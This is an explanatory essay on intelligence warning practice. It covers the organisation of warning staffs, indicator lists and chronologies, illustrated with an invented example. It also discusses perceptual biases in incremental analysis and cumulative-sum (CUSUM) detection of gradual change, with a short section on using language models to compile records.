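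Giving every analyst a warning duty avoids these problems but returns the work to people with deadlines. Jack Davis thought the CIA's doctrine that all its analysts do warning work was probably true of what the agency intended, but not necessarily of what it achieved. He admitted that in a unit with several functions, managers' orders or career incentives could let current work drive out in-depth work. He asked leaders to forbid this, add staff and attend to career incentives. He also wanted the National Intelligence Officer for Warning to issue independent warnings and give regular analysts a temporary base away from the pressures of their home units.

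His most distinctive proposal was that the officials who receive warnings should help choose the topics, select the indicators and monitor them. Officials who had picked a slow danger would presumably ask about it later, so some of their requests would favour warning. He offered Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, where policy officials and intelligence professionals prepare assessments together, as a rough and perhaps romanticised model. The risk is that officials will steer the analysis towards conclusions that suit them, and he relied on leaders to show zero tolerance of such abuse.

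As a compromise, the WMD Commission proposed a long-term research unit under the National Intelligence Council, which already concentrated on long-term questions. The unit would shield its analysts from daily demands, but at least half would serve temporarily, typically for two years. These temporary analysts would bring a feel for current intelligence and return to their old offices with deeper knowledge. Rotation should reduce isolation, but it has a drawback for cumulative warning, because a departing analyst's successor inherits the file without her memory of old reports.

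Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, reviewed the published literature and consulted practitioners, and found no satisfactory argument that warning analysts need talents that other good analysts lack. The main difference was a habit of thinking about what is possible instead of what is most probable. He thought training could teach this habit, although an analyst who has already settled on a conclusion will find it harder to challenge it.

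He was much less hopeful about whole offices. They face constant demand for current products, often promote people by output, and have to maintain agreed judgements. So although he thought every analyst could work as a warning analyst, he saw "a very strong case" against organising an agency on that assumption. Dedicated teams were likely to be better at considering unlikely possibilities, but had their own difficulties. Hybrid arrangements, in which specialists manage warning across the other offices, could provoke disputes over jurisdiction and often needed more authority and access to executives than they were likely to get.

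No one has compared the results of the different arrangements for warning, so the arguments for each rest on reasoned judgement. Jack Davis noted in 2002 that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics kept a scorecard of successful strategic warnings. Without one, it is hard to say whether a separate staff warns better than analysts who all share the duty. Grabo, Euan Davis and Proctor all think warning should be somebody's main job. The causes of the problem support their view, since analysts can easily postpone a duty they all share.

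### US warning bodies since 1975

Grabo attributes the end of the Watch Committee in 1975 only to "a variety of reasons". A smaller body, the Strategic Warning Staff, succeeded it for a period. Then a single official, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, took over direction of the national warning effort and coordinated warning across the agencies. This official was one of several senior officers who each covered a subject for the Director of Central Intelligence. The first of these officers had taken over the work of the Office of National Estimates when the government abolished it in 1973.

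Directors of Central Intelligence addressed warning several times. Proctor's bibliography lists a directive on national intelligence warning that one Director issued in May 1979 and a task force report of May 1992 on how to improve warning. In July 1992 the Director then sent a memorandum on warning to the interagency National Foreign Intelligence Board. In 2003 Jack Davis still assumed there would be a National Intelligence Officer for Warning to advise the regular units on method and get them a hearing from senior officials.

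The law that created the Director of National Intelligence required the new director to make someone responsible for ensuring that the agencies considered alternative analyses. The WMD Commission recommended "Mission Managers", who would each oversee collection and analysis on one priority subject but leave most of the analysis to the agencies. A manager could notice that nobody was doing long-term work on a subject, but the commission gave the managers many tasks besides warning.

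The post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning has since disappeared. Clarke and Eddy, two writers on warning whom Proctor quotes, refer to it in the past tense. They propose a small team in the Executive Office of the President that would look for emerging threats across all departments. The team would be close to the people who have to act, which should make warnings easier to deliver. Proctor expects it to face most of the problems that warning offices inside the agencies faced, and finds it unclear how it would monitor particular threats closely.

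Specialised warning work continued in the Defense Department, which issued a directive on its Defense Warning Network in 2020. Proctor had worked in a warning branch on the Joint Staff before his research, so he too was writing about his own profession. He favoured teams or task forces that would link analysts with decision-makers below the national level. Specialists would coordinate warning among the other analysts and sometimes have the authority to assign them work. Senior leaders would still have to decide how much of an office's output should go to current requests, and whether to reward analysts for other work.

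## Keeping the record: indicator lists, chronologies and files

The warning method Grabo describes is largely careful clerical work. Before any crisis, analysts draw up a list of indicators, the steps to watch for. As reports arrive, they extract the raw items that might show such a step, or anything else unusual, and note where each item came from and how far they trust it. They enter each item in a chronology under the date the event happened. From time to time they reread the whole chronology, look for gaps, and change what they ask collectors to find out.

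The last step matters because much of the record will be blank. If "takes trucks from civilian firms" is on the list and no one has reported whether this has happened, an analyst can ask the attaché whether the army has taken any trucks, or whether it is impossible to find out in that district.

### Drawing up an indicator list

Analysts draw on three kinds of knowledge to write an indicator list: logic and long precedent, the doctrine of the state concerned, and that state's conduct in a recent war or crisis. Logic and precedent yield a few items that fit almost any country. An attacker must supply its troops, move or at least alert them, and order the attack. It will probably also prepare its own population and, for a long war, shift part of the economy to military use.

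Knowledge of doctrine makes the list more specific, because officers tend to act as they were trained. Grabo reasons that if a unit's mobilisation plan calls for trucks from a local enterprise, the unit will very probably take them before it goes into combat. If the law limits a peacetime recall of reservists to three months, evidence that the army is keeping them longer could mean that the government has passed secret emergency decrees. Such details make the lists long, and a list may have a dozen or more lines for separate steps in mobilising manpower instead of just one.

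The best evidence for an indicator list is what the state did last time. Grabo preferred crises that ended in the use of force, because when a crisis dies down nobody can be sure which of the observed steps were real preparations. She also preferred recent crises. In 1972 she thought the Soviet preparations against Czechoslovakia were a much better guide than those against Hungary twelve years earlier, and the agencies had refined their Warsaw Pact lists accordingly. But a list drawn only from crises that ended in attack can't show how often the same steps led to nothing, so the files should include false alarms too.

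The earliest lists treated the communist countries as a single bloc. During the 1950s, offices wrote special lists for Berlin, Southeast Asia and the Taiwan Strait. The agencies later tried to replace these with shared lists that they all agreed on, with separate lists for the Soviet Union and China.

Grabo suspected that writing the indicator list was the most useful part. It makes analysts work through an adversary's preparations in detail, and it brings people who understand warning together with specialists who know how a division mobilises. She thought the time would probably not be wasted even if nobody used the finished list.

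### Why ticking off items fails

No list is complete, since each crisis includes steps that nobody had foreseen and that may never recur. According to Grabo, even a major mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the items on a comprehensive list, and collectors will observe only a fraction of those. If a list has 200 items, a real preparation for war involves 60, and collectors detect 20, the analyst will have ticked only 10 percent of the list just before the attack. That low percentage could make the danger seem smaller than it is.

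In a crisis, Grabo found it helpful to separate the steps that had definitely not occurred from those she had too little information to judge. Her list also kept steps that collectors would probably never detect, in case they learned of one by luck.

Agencies once sorted indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range phases. This made sense in theory, since some preparations take much longer than others, but it could mislead analysts about how much time was left. An army may build a new road towards a frontier for immediate use or as a precaution for years ahead. One Soviet regiment received its ammunition three months before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, although issuing ammunition looks like a last-minute step. Reports also arrive late, so a step that seems new may have been under way for weeks.

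By 1972 most lists had dropped the phases, so analysts had to judge the timing of each step from the evidence instead of reading it off the list. These lists had also dropped some preparations that were too slow to be useful indicators. A decision to build many more submarines, for example, may have little to do with any particular war.

Grabo wrote that merely ticking off items "has never produced warning" and never would. A tick beside "calls up reservists" doesn't record how many men the army called, where they went or what else happened that week, so an exercise and an invasion could produce the same ticks.

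The lists were not much help to collectors abroad either. An attaché reading one would find many items he could never observe and others too general to use. He already had a better sense of what was abnormal in his area than the list could give him. In a developing crisis, he needed to know that something might be coming, exactly what to look for and where, and which routine requests he could ignore. Grabo saw more promise in short lists written for a particular city or district by people who knew it well.

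### What to keep and where to put it

An indicator list also makes a poor filing system. Grabo warned analysts against creating a heading for every item, because many headings would stay empty and many reports would fit none of them. Broad headings such as mobilisation work better. For example, an analyst might go a whole career without learning in time that a front-line company had received maps of the ground across the frontier. If she did, she would recognise the report's importance without a heading for it, and war would probably start before she could file it.

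The file should contain the raw report, copied word for word or competently summarised, with the original notes on its source and reliability. Analysts can discard most daily summaries and situation reports, which often repeat data from two days earlier. Grabo favoured having duty officers extract promising items around the clock into an informal daily sheet. Analysts then clipped the items and put them on cards, with headings in pencil so that they could be changed. In the 2002 edition, Grabo replaced the cards with computer files and advised analysts to keep more rather than less when in doubt.

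Files for current intelligence go out of date quickly, but good warning files become more useful with age. For ten years there was little demand for studies of how the Soviet Union had reacted to the Hungarian revolt of 1956, but interest revived during the Czechoslovak crisis in the summer of 1968. Studies of the Soviet reaction to the Suez crisis were suddenly in demand during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. By 1972 most analysts' research files on China's intervention in Korea no longer existed, and Grabo counted the few that remained among the most valuable files in intelligence.

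### One set of reports in two orders

Grabo considered a properly prepared chronology the most useful method of indications analysis. It briefly records every known development, alleged plan or rumour that might be a sign of aggressive action or other abnormal activity. It also includes important acts by the analyst's own side and by other countries, since an adversary may be reacting to them. Analysts can enter items without proving that they are connected, as long as a connection is possible, even if remote.

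The example of the reservists' identity cards shows why the order matters. The first table lists ten invented reports in the order an office received them.

| Received | Report | Source and reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | The neighbouring state announces a joint exercise with an ally | Public statement, confirmed |
| 20 March | The army issues new identity cards to reservists | Local newspaper, confirmed |
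| 12 April | The state grain agency buys wheat abroad | Trade press, confirmed |
| 19 April | Army inspectors visit trucking firms | One traveller, unconfirmed |
| 7 May | The army calls up reservists near the border | Military attaché, confirmed |
| 21 May | The chief of staff cancels a foreign visit | Foreign diplomat, probably true |
| 3 June | The railway sets aside tank wagons for the army | Former rail clerk, unconfirmed |
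| 10 June | The army takes trucks from civilian firms | Several witnesses, confirmed |
| 17 June | Hospitals near the border order extra beds | Doctor's letter, unconfirmed |
| 24 June | Army printers begin work on maps of the neighbouring state | Defector, unconfirmed |

In this order, the signs look scattered until June, when four reports arrive and the pace seems to quicken. The second table lists the same ten items by the date each event happened.

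| Happened | Event | Received |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Neighbour announces joint exercise | 4 March |
| **9 March** | **Chief of staff cancels visit** | 21 May |
| **11 March** | **Hospitals order beds** | 17 June |
| **12 March** | **Army issues identity cards** | 20 March |
| **13 March** | **Printers begin work on maps** | 24 June |
| **14 March** | **Railway sets aside tank wagons** | 3 June |
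| 2 April | Grain agency buys wheat | 12 April |
| 15 April | Inspectors visit trucking firms | 19 April |
| 6 May | Army calls up reservists | 7 May |
| 8 June | Army takes trucks | 10 June |

Five of the events took place within six days in March, but the reports of them arrived over more than three months. Only one of the four June reports was about something that happened in June. The cluster suggests that the leadership made a decision in early March and that several organisations then began to carry it out. Grabo expected this pattern during serious military preparations, and thought a chronology could help identify when a decision was made.

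It does not show what the leaders decided. The neighbour had announced its exercise five days before the cluster began, so the preparations could be defensive. But the analyst can now ask collectors better questions, such as whether the leaders met between 4 and 9 March, whether hospitals far from the border also ordered beds, and where the tank wagons are now.

### Why the record admits unconfirmed items

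If the analyst had entered only confirmed reports, the March cluster would have contained only the identity cards. Grabo's rule was to keep any potentially significant fragment until the analyst could be reasonably sure that it was wrong or had a satisfactory innocent explanation. An analyst can keep an item without believing it, but the entry should state the doubt. Some reports remain doubtful even after the crisis, which is one reason later inquiries disagree about what was relevant.

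This rule conflicts with the usual practice in order-of-battle analysis, which tracks the units, strengths and locations of foreign armed forces. Order-of-battle specialists examined each unit separately and "accepted" that it existed or had moved only when they had positive evidence, preferably including the unit's number. Warning analysts had to assume that what they could prove was probably the minimum. If there were signs of a large call-up and they saw some units mobilising, they would think it likely that others were too.

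During the Vietnam War, analysts were slow at first to accept that North Vietnamese regiments had entered South Vietnam. According to Grabo, the first two arrived in the winter of 1964–65, and order-of-battle analysts took ten months to accept that they were there. Another regiment arrived in February, and the analysts accepted it in July. Once they had accepted several more, and accepted that North Vietnam was sending whole regiments, the delay rarely exceeded two months and was often shorter.

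Analysts had similar trouble with North Vietnam's mobilisation in 1965. Much of the evidence came from Hanoi's own public statements that "the front" in the South needed thousands of men, and many analysts dismissed these as propaganda. Order-of-battle evidence confirmed the mobilisation months, and in some cases years, later. A few years on, analysts routinely accepted such statements as evidence of larger call-ups.

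Grabo blamed these delays on the novelty of the evidence, which would have met the standards analysts adopted later. The change in standards was partly reasonable, because once analysts know that an enemy is sending whole regiments, a report of one more deserves greater belief than the first report did. But a chronology could have listed the early reports as unconfirmed during those ten months without changing the official count of enemy units.

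### Do the entries belong together?

Critics complain that chronologies link events merely because they happened at the same time. Grabo concedes that this criticism can be valid when an analyst has put in "everything but the kitchen sink" to make a case look ominous. In the invented example, the hospitals may have ordered beds because of a measles outbreak, and the start of a new budget year could have led several agencies to place orders in the same week.

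Long chronologies are especially likely to contain accidental clusters. If an analyst enters 300 unrelated events spread over 300 days, an average six-day period will contain six of them, so a cluster of five is not unusual. The ten events in the example cover 97 days, or about 0.6 per six days on average. Five in six days is therefore much more striking, though less striking than it would be if the analyst had not chosen the ten items for their possible connection to war.

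Grabo replies that after a crisis, people nearly always judge more of the information to have been relevant than they did at the time. She adds that a large and risky venture affects many parts of a state's activity, so oddities in apparently unrelated fields may have the same cause. For much of 1962, the US analysts studying the Soviet Union and Berlin worked largely independently of those studying Latin America. It appeared only in retrospect that the Soviet announcement of higher combat readiness that September was probably timed to coincide with the arrival of the first strategic missiles in Cuba.

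Her reply is a good argument for recording doubtful items but a weaker one for believing they are connected, because it rests on crises that really happened. Nobody holds an inquiry into a suspicious cluster that came to nothing, so false connections are less likely to be discovered.

The best safeguard is to keep compiling separate from interpreting. The analyst enters an item because it might be relevant, and later considers whether it fits preparation for war, something short of war, peace, or none of these. Grabo recommended going through every item this way, and thought almost any method that forced analysts to do so would help. Analysts can go further and give the items numerical weights.

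### The labour, and early computers

Grabo admitted that a chronology takes a great deal of conscientious work, and thought this was probably the main reason analysts prepared so few. Suppose ten items a day deserve an entry, and each takes six minutes to check, date and summarise. That is an hour a day, which an office might manage, but a crisis that brings ten times as many items would require ten hours. In a sudden crisis, she advised analysts to let the files and even the chronology go if they could not otherwise report and analyse new material, so the record has to exist before the crisis begins.

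In 1972 Grabo doubted that computers could determine whether an attack was coming, because warning problems rarely repeated themselves, the data were incomplete, and whoever chose what to enter might influence the result more than the policymaker did. She also feared that a computer that weighed the quantity of evidence would be easier to deceive than an alert analyst.

Grabo saw more use for computers in finding rare facts quickly. When the first reports in the Cuban missile crisis said that some Soviet units were at "combat readiness number one", the people responsible for US warning judgements could not find out through readily available channels whether this was the highest or the lowest state of readiness. The answer was in Soviet documents that came to light after the crisis. Grabo wanted a computer to store such material, including military terms, soldiers' slang, wartime names of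 headquarters and the locations of alternate command posts. Experts would have to review it regularly, since an inaccurate collection could be worse than none.

Clarkson, Krasno and Kidd (1980), in *Indications and Warning Analysis Management System (IWAMS)*, proposed a more ambitious system to the Pentagon's advanced research agency. They worried that as people learn more about a problem, they forget how they used to see it. Their computer would store analysts' past judgements and reasons as well as the reports, serving as an "extrasomatic memory", or memory outside the body. A later reader could then see how an analyst had interpreted the March report in March, before anyone knew about the trucks.

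In this design, analysts would compare incoming reports with the indicators, then review those that matched none of them for signs of an unfamiliar kind of threat. The system would also measure the backlog of unanalysed reports at each stage. This would address one reason current work takes priority, because managers could see neglected reading as easily as a missed deadline.

Clarkson and colleagues informally tried a mock-up at a US warning centre, using North Korea as the subject, and became more confident that the system was feasible. The trial was too limited to show whether the system improved warning. In their worked example of a single report, the analyst chose to skip the search for novel threats, and the system recorded that choice but did not prevent it. They too thought that no machine could ultimately replace the analyst.

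### What AI tools change

The language models of 2025 and 2026 can do much of the clerical work that made chronologies so slow to compile. They can read a report in a foreign language, draft a one-line entry, and suggest a date for the event. If checking a draft takes one minute and writing an entry from scratch takes six, the hundred items of a crisis day take an hour and forty minutes instead of ten hours.

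They also make old reports easier to find. A keyword search for "reservist" will miss a letter that mentions postmen delivering bundles of army envelopes, but a search by meaning may find it. With the Soviet documents on file, an analyst could probably settle the question about "combat readiness number one" in minutes. Software can also compare each new item with the entire file, which an analyst facing a deadline rarely has time to do.

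A report received in June may give the date of an event only as "in the spring". If a tool mistakenly enters the June date as the date of the event, the chronology will place the event by when the report arrived and hide any cluster it belongs to. Each entry therefore needs the date of the event, the date of receipt, a note of how exact they are, and a link to the original report.

The critics' objection also becomes more serious when comparing entries takes little effort. A model asked to find connections among 300 entries will probably offer some, with a fluent explanation for each, whether or not the events are related. It may also count three reports as independent when all of them came from the same rumour. It can search only the files it has permission to open, whereas Grabo insisted in 1972 that her proposed store of basic facts should take account of the most highly classified material.

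Grabo observed that analysts who keep their own files do much of their research as they go along, whereas those who rely on a library have to begin it when a question comes up. An analyst who lets software do all the filing may have a better record but remember less of it. She can remember more by approving the entries herself and regularly reading the chronology from beginning to end.

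## How gradual change escapes notice and how it is detected

People who receive evidence one piece at a time can reach a different conclusion from people who see the same evidence together. An analyst who enters each report in a chronology as it arrives may therefore benefit from rereading the whole list later, even though she already knows about the reservists' identity cards, the call-up and the trucks. Statisticians face a related problem in factories and disease surveillance, where a measurement can move a little further from normal each week without any single reading looking wrong.

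### Fitting each report into the existing view

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles that Richards Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986 on how people judge incomplete information. In the chapter *Perception*, he argues that people form an impression from very little information but need much more to give it up, and that meanwhile they fit new information into it. An analyst who believes a state is holding routine training can explain the cards as a change of procedure, the call-up as a refresher course and the trucks as help with the harvest. No single report is enough to change her mind, and she never weighs the three together.

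Heuer illustrates how gradual change escapes notice with a series of drawings by Gerald Fisher in which a man changes almost imperceptibly into a woman. People who see only one of the middle drawings are equally likely to see a man or a woman. People who start from the man's end keep seeing a man long after a newcomer would see a woman, and those who start from the other end make the opposite mistake. Heuer thinks this explains why someone new to a country sometimes notices what colleagues with ten years' experience have missed.

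Heuer adds that the routine of current intelligence makes the problem worse. Officials most want an interpretation within two or three days of an event, before much solid information is available, so the analyst has to rely on her existing assumptions. Once she has written down her view, she and her office both have a stake in defending it. Heuer quotes the US agencies' review of their own work before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, which found that analysts often worked from "the day's take" and hastily compared it with the previous day's material. The review called this "incremental analysis", a term the Church Committee also used in 1976.

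In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) proposed that people more easily fit contradictory information about another state into their existing view when they consider it "bit by bit" than when it comes all at once. Each piece conflicts only slightly with that view, so people may not notice the conflict, may dismiss it as unimportant, or may make an exception for it without changing the view. When the information comes all at once, the contradiction is much clearer, and people are more likely to rethink the whole view.

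An analyst can lose evidence by treating each small doubt as no doubt before the next report arrives. Suppose twelve reports should each raise her concern by 0.4 on some scale, and she rounds her concern to the nearest whole number after each one. Her concern returns to 0 every time. If she adds all twelve before rounding, she gets 4.8, which rounds to 5. She can receive the reports one by one without losing evidence, as long as she doesn't round between them.

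Jervis argues that fitting facts to a theory is not always irrational, and he warns against condemning it too quickly. Nobody could work if they gave up their theories whenever a fact failed to fit, and most odd observations really are mistakes. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande found that a star seemed to have moved. Because he knew this was unreasonable, he crossed out one observation and put a question mark beside the other, and so missed the chance to discover Neptune. Jervis also points out that Churchill, who happened to be right about Hitler, fitted each Nazi action into his own beliefs much as Chamberlain did.

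Jervis's article offers hypotheses, supported by examples and by experiments on related questions. Heuer's chapter supports these hypotheses, but not fully independently, because it cites a later book by Jervis and both writers rely on the same experiment with playing cards of the wrong colour. Heuer expected that psychologists might find his account of their research too simple.

### The blurred pictures

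The experiment that Heuer applies most directly to intelligence is Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter's, published in 1964. *Object Recognition's Garden Path* (Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes its design. Participants watched eight colour slides come gradually into focus. The slides began at one of three levels of blur and took 13, 35 or 122 seconds to focus. The projection always stopped before the picture was fully sharp, and the participants then reported what they saw.

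The blurrier the starting picture, the fewer people could identify the final one. Bruner and Potter concluded that people form a guess early and keep it until something obviously contradicts it. Heuer also reports that the longer people looked at a blurred picture, the clearer it had to become before they recognised it. In their summary, Rohrlich and colleagues say only that viewing time made a difference, without giving the direction, so the finding about initial blur is safer to rely on.

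Several later experiments tested the effect. In one by Rohrlich and colleagues, 40 students tried to identify 30 line drawings, each with five levels of blur. They saw some drawings only in the clearest version and others after one to four blurrier versions. At almost every level of blur, students recognised fewer drawings if they had started with a blurrier version. In another experiment, the effect persisted when students looked at other pictures for up to 105 seconds between versions.

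These experiments cast some doubt on Bruner and Potter's explanation that people are slow because they cling to a wrong guess. If that were the reason, people who had not guessed should do better, but students identified the next picture correctly 44 percent of the time after a wrong guess and 43 percent of the time after no guess. In a 1991 study by Snodgrass and Hirshman, telling people whether each guess was right did not significantly reduce the delay. Rohrlich and colleagues think the error comes earlier, when the viewer decides which shapes belong together. For example, people who took a puppy's shadow for part of its body guessed that the puppy was a bull or a grand piano.

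The effect also depends on how the picture is degraded. When Rohrlich and colleagues showed people scattered squares of a picture and added more each time, those who had started with fewer squares did not do significantly worse. Earlier studies with fragments had mixed results, and in one the delay disappeared after people saw a blank screen for less than a second.

Raw intelligence reports are arguably more like fragments of a picture than a blurred version of it. A report that "the army has called up reservists near the border" gives one clear detail and leaves large gaps around it. A daily summary that gives only a general impression of the evidence is closer to a blur. If the comparison holds, a file of raw reports should mislead readers less than a stack of old summaries, although nobody has tested this with analysts. The experiments also lasted minutes, while a warning problem can last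 months, and Heuer qualified his own conclusion with "if the results of this experiment can be generalized."

If they can, this raises a problem for Grabo's ideal analyst, who starts collecting fragments when a threat is barely visible. Heuer reasons that this person may be at a disadvantage compared with a policymaker who first looks at the problem later, when the evidence is better. He advises agencies to re-examine important problems periodically "from the ground up". A colleague who reads the whole chronology in one sitting would see the evidence together and have no earlier judgement to defend, though she might need help recognising which entries describe ordinary behaviour.

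As another safeguard, Jervis suggests writing down in advance what evidence would count for and against a view. An analyst who wrote in April that routine training would not require civilian trucks would find it harder to explain the trucks away in June.

### When last year's anomaly becomes normal

An analyst needs a baseline, a record of normal behaviour, to identify something as unusual. An anomaly is a departure from the baseline that has no established explanation. Even an analyst with no fixed opinion can miss gradual change if the baseline shifts along with the behaviour.

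Euan Davis described this problem in his 1969 article as "constantly changing base lines which make last year's abnormalities this year's norms." Before the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the Soviet Union had not consistently kept a squadron of surface warships in the Mediterranean year-round. Two years later the squadron was always there, near the US Sixth Fleet, and gradually growing. Soviet heavy bombers also flew far enough from their usual areas to set off radar reactions in Iceland and on the North American east coast. Analysts would have called the number and distance of these flights abnormal a few years earlier, but by 1969 they tended to consider them more or less normal.

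The analysts were partly right to adjust their baseline, since by 1969 an alarm every day a Soviet warship was in the Mediterranean would have been useless. But an analyst who compares the squadron only with the previous year's will see a little growth each time and may never ask what it can do now that it could not do in 1966. To answer that question, she needs the 1966 baseline as well as the current one.

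Repeated activity can mislead analysts into treating it as normal, even if it never increases. Davis notes that the North Korean army had often been active near the border before June 1950, and each time it had turned out to be preparing for manoeuvres. He asks how anyone could have distinguished the June preparations from the earlier ones. Counting the activity might not have helped, since its purpose could have changed while the amount stayed normal.

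Outside intelligence work, people's memories also adjust to gradual change. Environmental researchers call this shifting baseline syndrome. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* cites research by Moore and colleagues, who found that people's idea of normal weather adjusts over about five years. The review *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* includes an Alaskan study in which young people were over 70 percent less likely than old people to think water supplies had deteriorated. Other studies found little or no difference between generations, and the review acknowledges that older people may misremember the past.

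Written records can have a similar gap. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* compares historical archives with natural traces of past droughts and floods, and points to chroniclers' long-standing habit of recording anomalies and leaving out normal conditions. A warning file that contains only suspicious reports has the same defect. If the analyst never recorded how many trucks crossed the border district in a quiet month, she can't tell whether 110 in a week is a lot.

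### Adding up small departures

Statisticians have a simple method for detecting small, lasting changes, called the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection. It illustrates why accumulated evidence can reveal changes that are hard to see in single readings. It was not Grabo's method, and much of the evidence she worked with could not be measured this way.

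Suppose an observer counts the army trucks that cross a bridge near the border each week. Over several quiet years the count averaged 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation measures how widely the counts scatter around their average. The count then rises to 110 and stays there.

An observer who judges each week by itself might raise an alarm only when the count is more than three standard deviations above normal, which here means more than 130 trucks. With a steady 110, that alarm never sounds. The cumulative sum instead carries each week's excess forward:

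S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + x_t − m − k)

Here t is the week number. That week's reading, x_t, and the normal level, m, are both measured in standard deviations, so x_t − m is the distance above normal. S_t is the running sum, which starts at zero, and S_(t-1) is the sum from the week before. The observer subtracts the allowance, k, each week so that ordinary variation does not build up. The expression "max(0, …)" means that the observer replaces a negative result with zero. The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a chosen level, h. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a software manual, calls k the reference value and h the decision interval.

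A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5. If the count stays at 110, one standard deviation above normal, each week adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the sum. After ten weeks the sum is 5, which does not exceed the alarm level. In the eleventh week it reaches 5.5 and triggers the alarm, although no weekly count has come near 130.

*Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), explains why the formula needs both the allowance and the return to zero. A plain running total of the departures from normal would wander further from zero over time even if nothing had changed, because chance highs and lows do not cancel exactly. The allowance lowers the sum every week, so only a lasting rise can overcome it. The return to zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a large negative total, which would delay the alarm when a change came.

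Real counts would vary from week to week. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, gives an example with 15 random readings and a standard deviation of 5. The first seven come from a process that averages 50, and the other eight from one that averages about 56.5. No reading falls outside the three-standard-deviation limits, but the cumulative sum signals the shift at the twelfth reading, the fifth after the process changed.

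The same example shows that the sum can be a poor guide to when a change began. Bourazas estimates the date as that of the reading immediately after the sum was last at zero. In the textbook's example, that would be the second reading, six before the real change, because an early run of slightly high readings had kept the sum just above zero. An analyst looking for the date of a decision would still need to consult her chronology.

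### Small lasting changes and large sudden ones

Statisticians compare alarm rules by their average run length, the average number of readings before the alarm sounds. A short run is better after a real change because the change is detected sooner, but a long run is better when nothing has changed because every alarm is then false. The textbook chapter gives these averages for the three-deviation rule and for a cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

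| Size of the change, in standard deviations | Three-deviation rule | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| No change (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The cumulative sum detects a change of one standard deviation in about ten weeks, and the three-deviation rule in about forty-four. The sum also raises fewer false alarms. For a change of three standard deviations or more, the three-deviation rule is faster, but by less than one reading on average. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, a guide for users of statistical software, gives a finer comparison, in which the two rules are about equal near 2.5 standard deviations.

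The rule that uses only the latest reading is an extreme case of the cumulative sum. Bourazas shows that setting k to 3 and h to 0 produces it, since the sum then signals whenever one reading is more than three standard deviations above normal. He also cites a proof that when k is half the size of a change, no other rule with the same rate of false alarms detects that change sooner on average. The latest-value rule is therefore ideal for a change of six standard deviations, which in the example would be a jump in the weekly count from 100 trucks to 160.

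An editor who asks whether today's item is striking enough to print is applying something like the latest-value rule. This rule works well for a coup or a sudden mass movement of troops, but it can delay detection of slow preparations by months. Neither rule is better for every kind of change, and both the textbook and Bourazas mention using the two together.

### When the baseline follows the readings

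These calculations keep the normal level at 100 trucks. Suppose instead that the observer takes "normal" to be the average of the previous four weeks. When the count rises to 110 and stays there, the sum reaches 0.5 in the first week and peaks at 0.75, which is too low to trigger the alarm. By the fifth week the four-week average is also 110, so there is no excess to record and the sum is back at zero.

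A slow, continuing rise is even harder to notice. Suppose the number of trucks crossing the bridge each week grows by one every week, so the count is 101 in the first week, 102 in the second and 152 after a year. The standard deviation stays at 10.

| Week | Trucks | Sum with the baseline fixed at 100 | Average of the previous four weeks | Trucks above that average | Sum with the four-week baseline |
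|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 0 | 102.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 110 | 1.5 | 107.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 15 | 115 | 5.5 | 112.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 31 | 131 | 35.1 | 128.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 52 | 152 | 112.8 | 149.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

With the fixed baseline, the cumulative sum signals in week 15 and the three-deviation rule signals in week 31, the first week with more than 130 trucks. With the four-week baseline, neither rule signals, because each week's count is only 2.5 trucks above the recent average, which is less than the allowance of half a standard deviation, or 5 trucks. An observer using this baseline would miss any steady rise of up to two trucks a week, however long it lasted. At two additional trucks a week, traffic would double in 50 weeks.

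Some disease surveillance systems use short, moving baselines. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* examines a group of methods that calculate the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven readings and raise an alarm if the new reading is more than three standard deviations above that mean. Another version leaves a gap between the baseline and the day it is testing. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks* calls this gap a "guard band". It keeps the latest cases out of the baseline, so the start of an outbreak does not immediately count as normal.

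A gap would help the truck observer only a little. If she averaged seven weeks and left out the two most recent, her cumulative sum would not signal the slow rise until week 57, when 157 trucks were crossing.

There are good reasons to use a recent baseline. *FluBreaks*, a study of early epidemic detection, notes that a shorter baseline protects the method from seasonal changes. Flu cases rise every winter and grain truck traffic rises every autumn, so a fixed yearly average would produce an alarm each time. Older records may also be unusable if the collection method has changed. A short baseline suits a fast-growing outbreak but is a poor choice for watching a state that may take a year to prepare.

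One solution is to keep two baselines. *Decoding climate anomalies* compares the European heatwave of August 2003 with different reference periods. The heatwave looks extreme against a 30-year average, but most decision-makers would probably not consider it extreme against the hot, dry years from 2018 to 2022. Using several reference periods shows how the choice of baseline affects the judgment. The truck observer could compare this October with last month to detect a sudden jump, and with the Octobers of several quiet years to detect a slow rise without mistaking harvest traffic for one.

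An office can also require analysts to record each change of baseline as a decision. When analysts accepted the Mediterranean squadron as normal, they could have noted the date, the reason and the previous norm. Later reviewers could then see how far "normal" had moved and check whether the reason still held.

### Early detection and false alarms

A lower alarm level leads to earlier detection but more false alarms. Bourazas gives the alarm levels for different false alarm rates and a formula for estimating the average delay in detecting a real change. The table applies the formula to a rise of one standard deviation, with k = 0.5 and a sum used to detect only increases.

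| Average number of readings before a false alarm | Alarm level h | Average delay in detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.2 | 4.8 readings |
| 100 | 2.8 | 6.1 readings |
| 200 | 3.5 | 7.4 readings |
| 500 | 4.4 | 9.1 readings |
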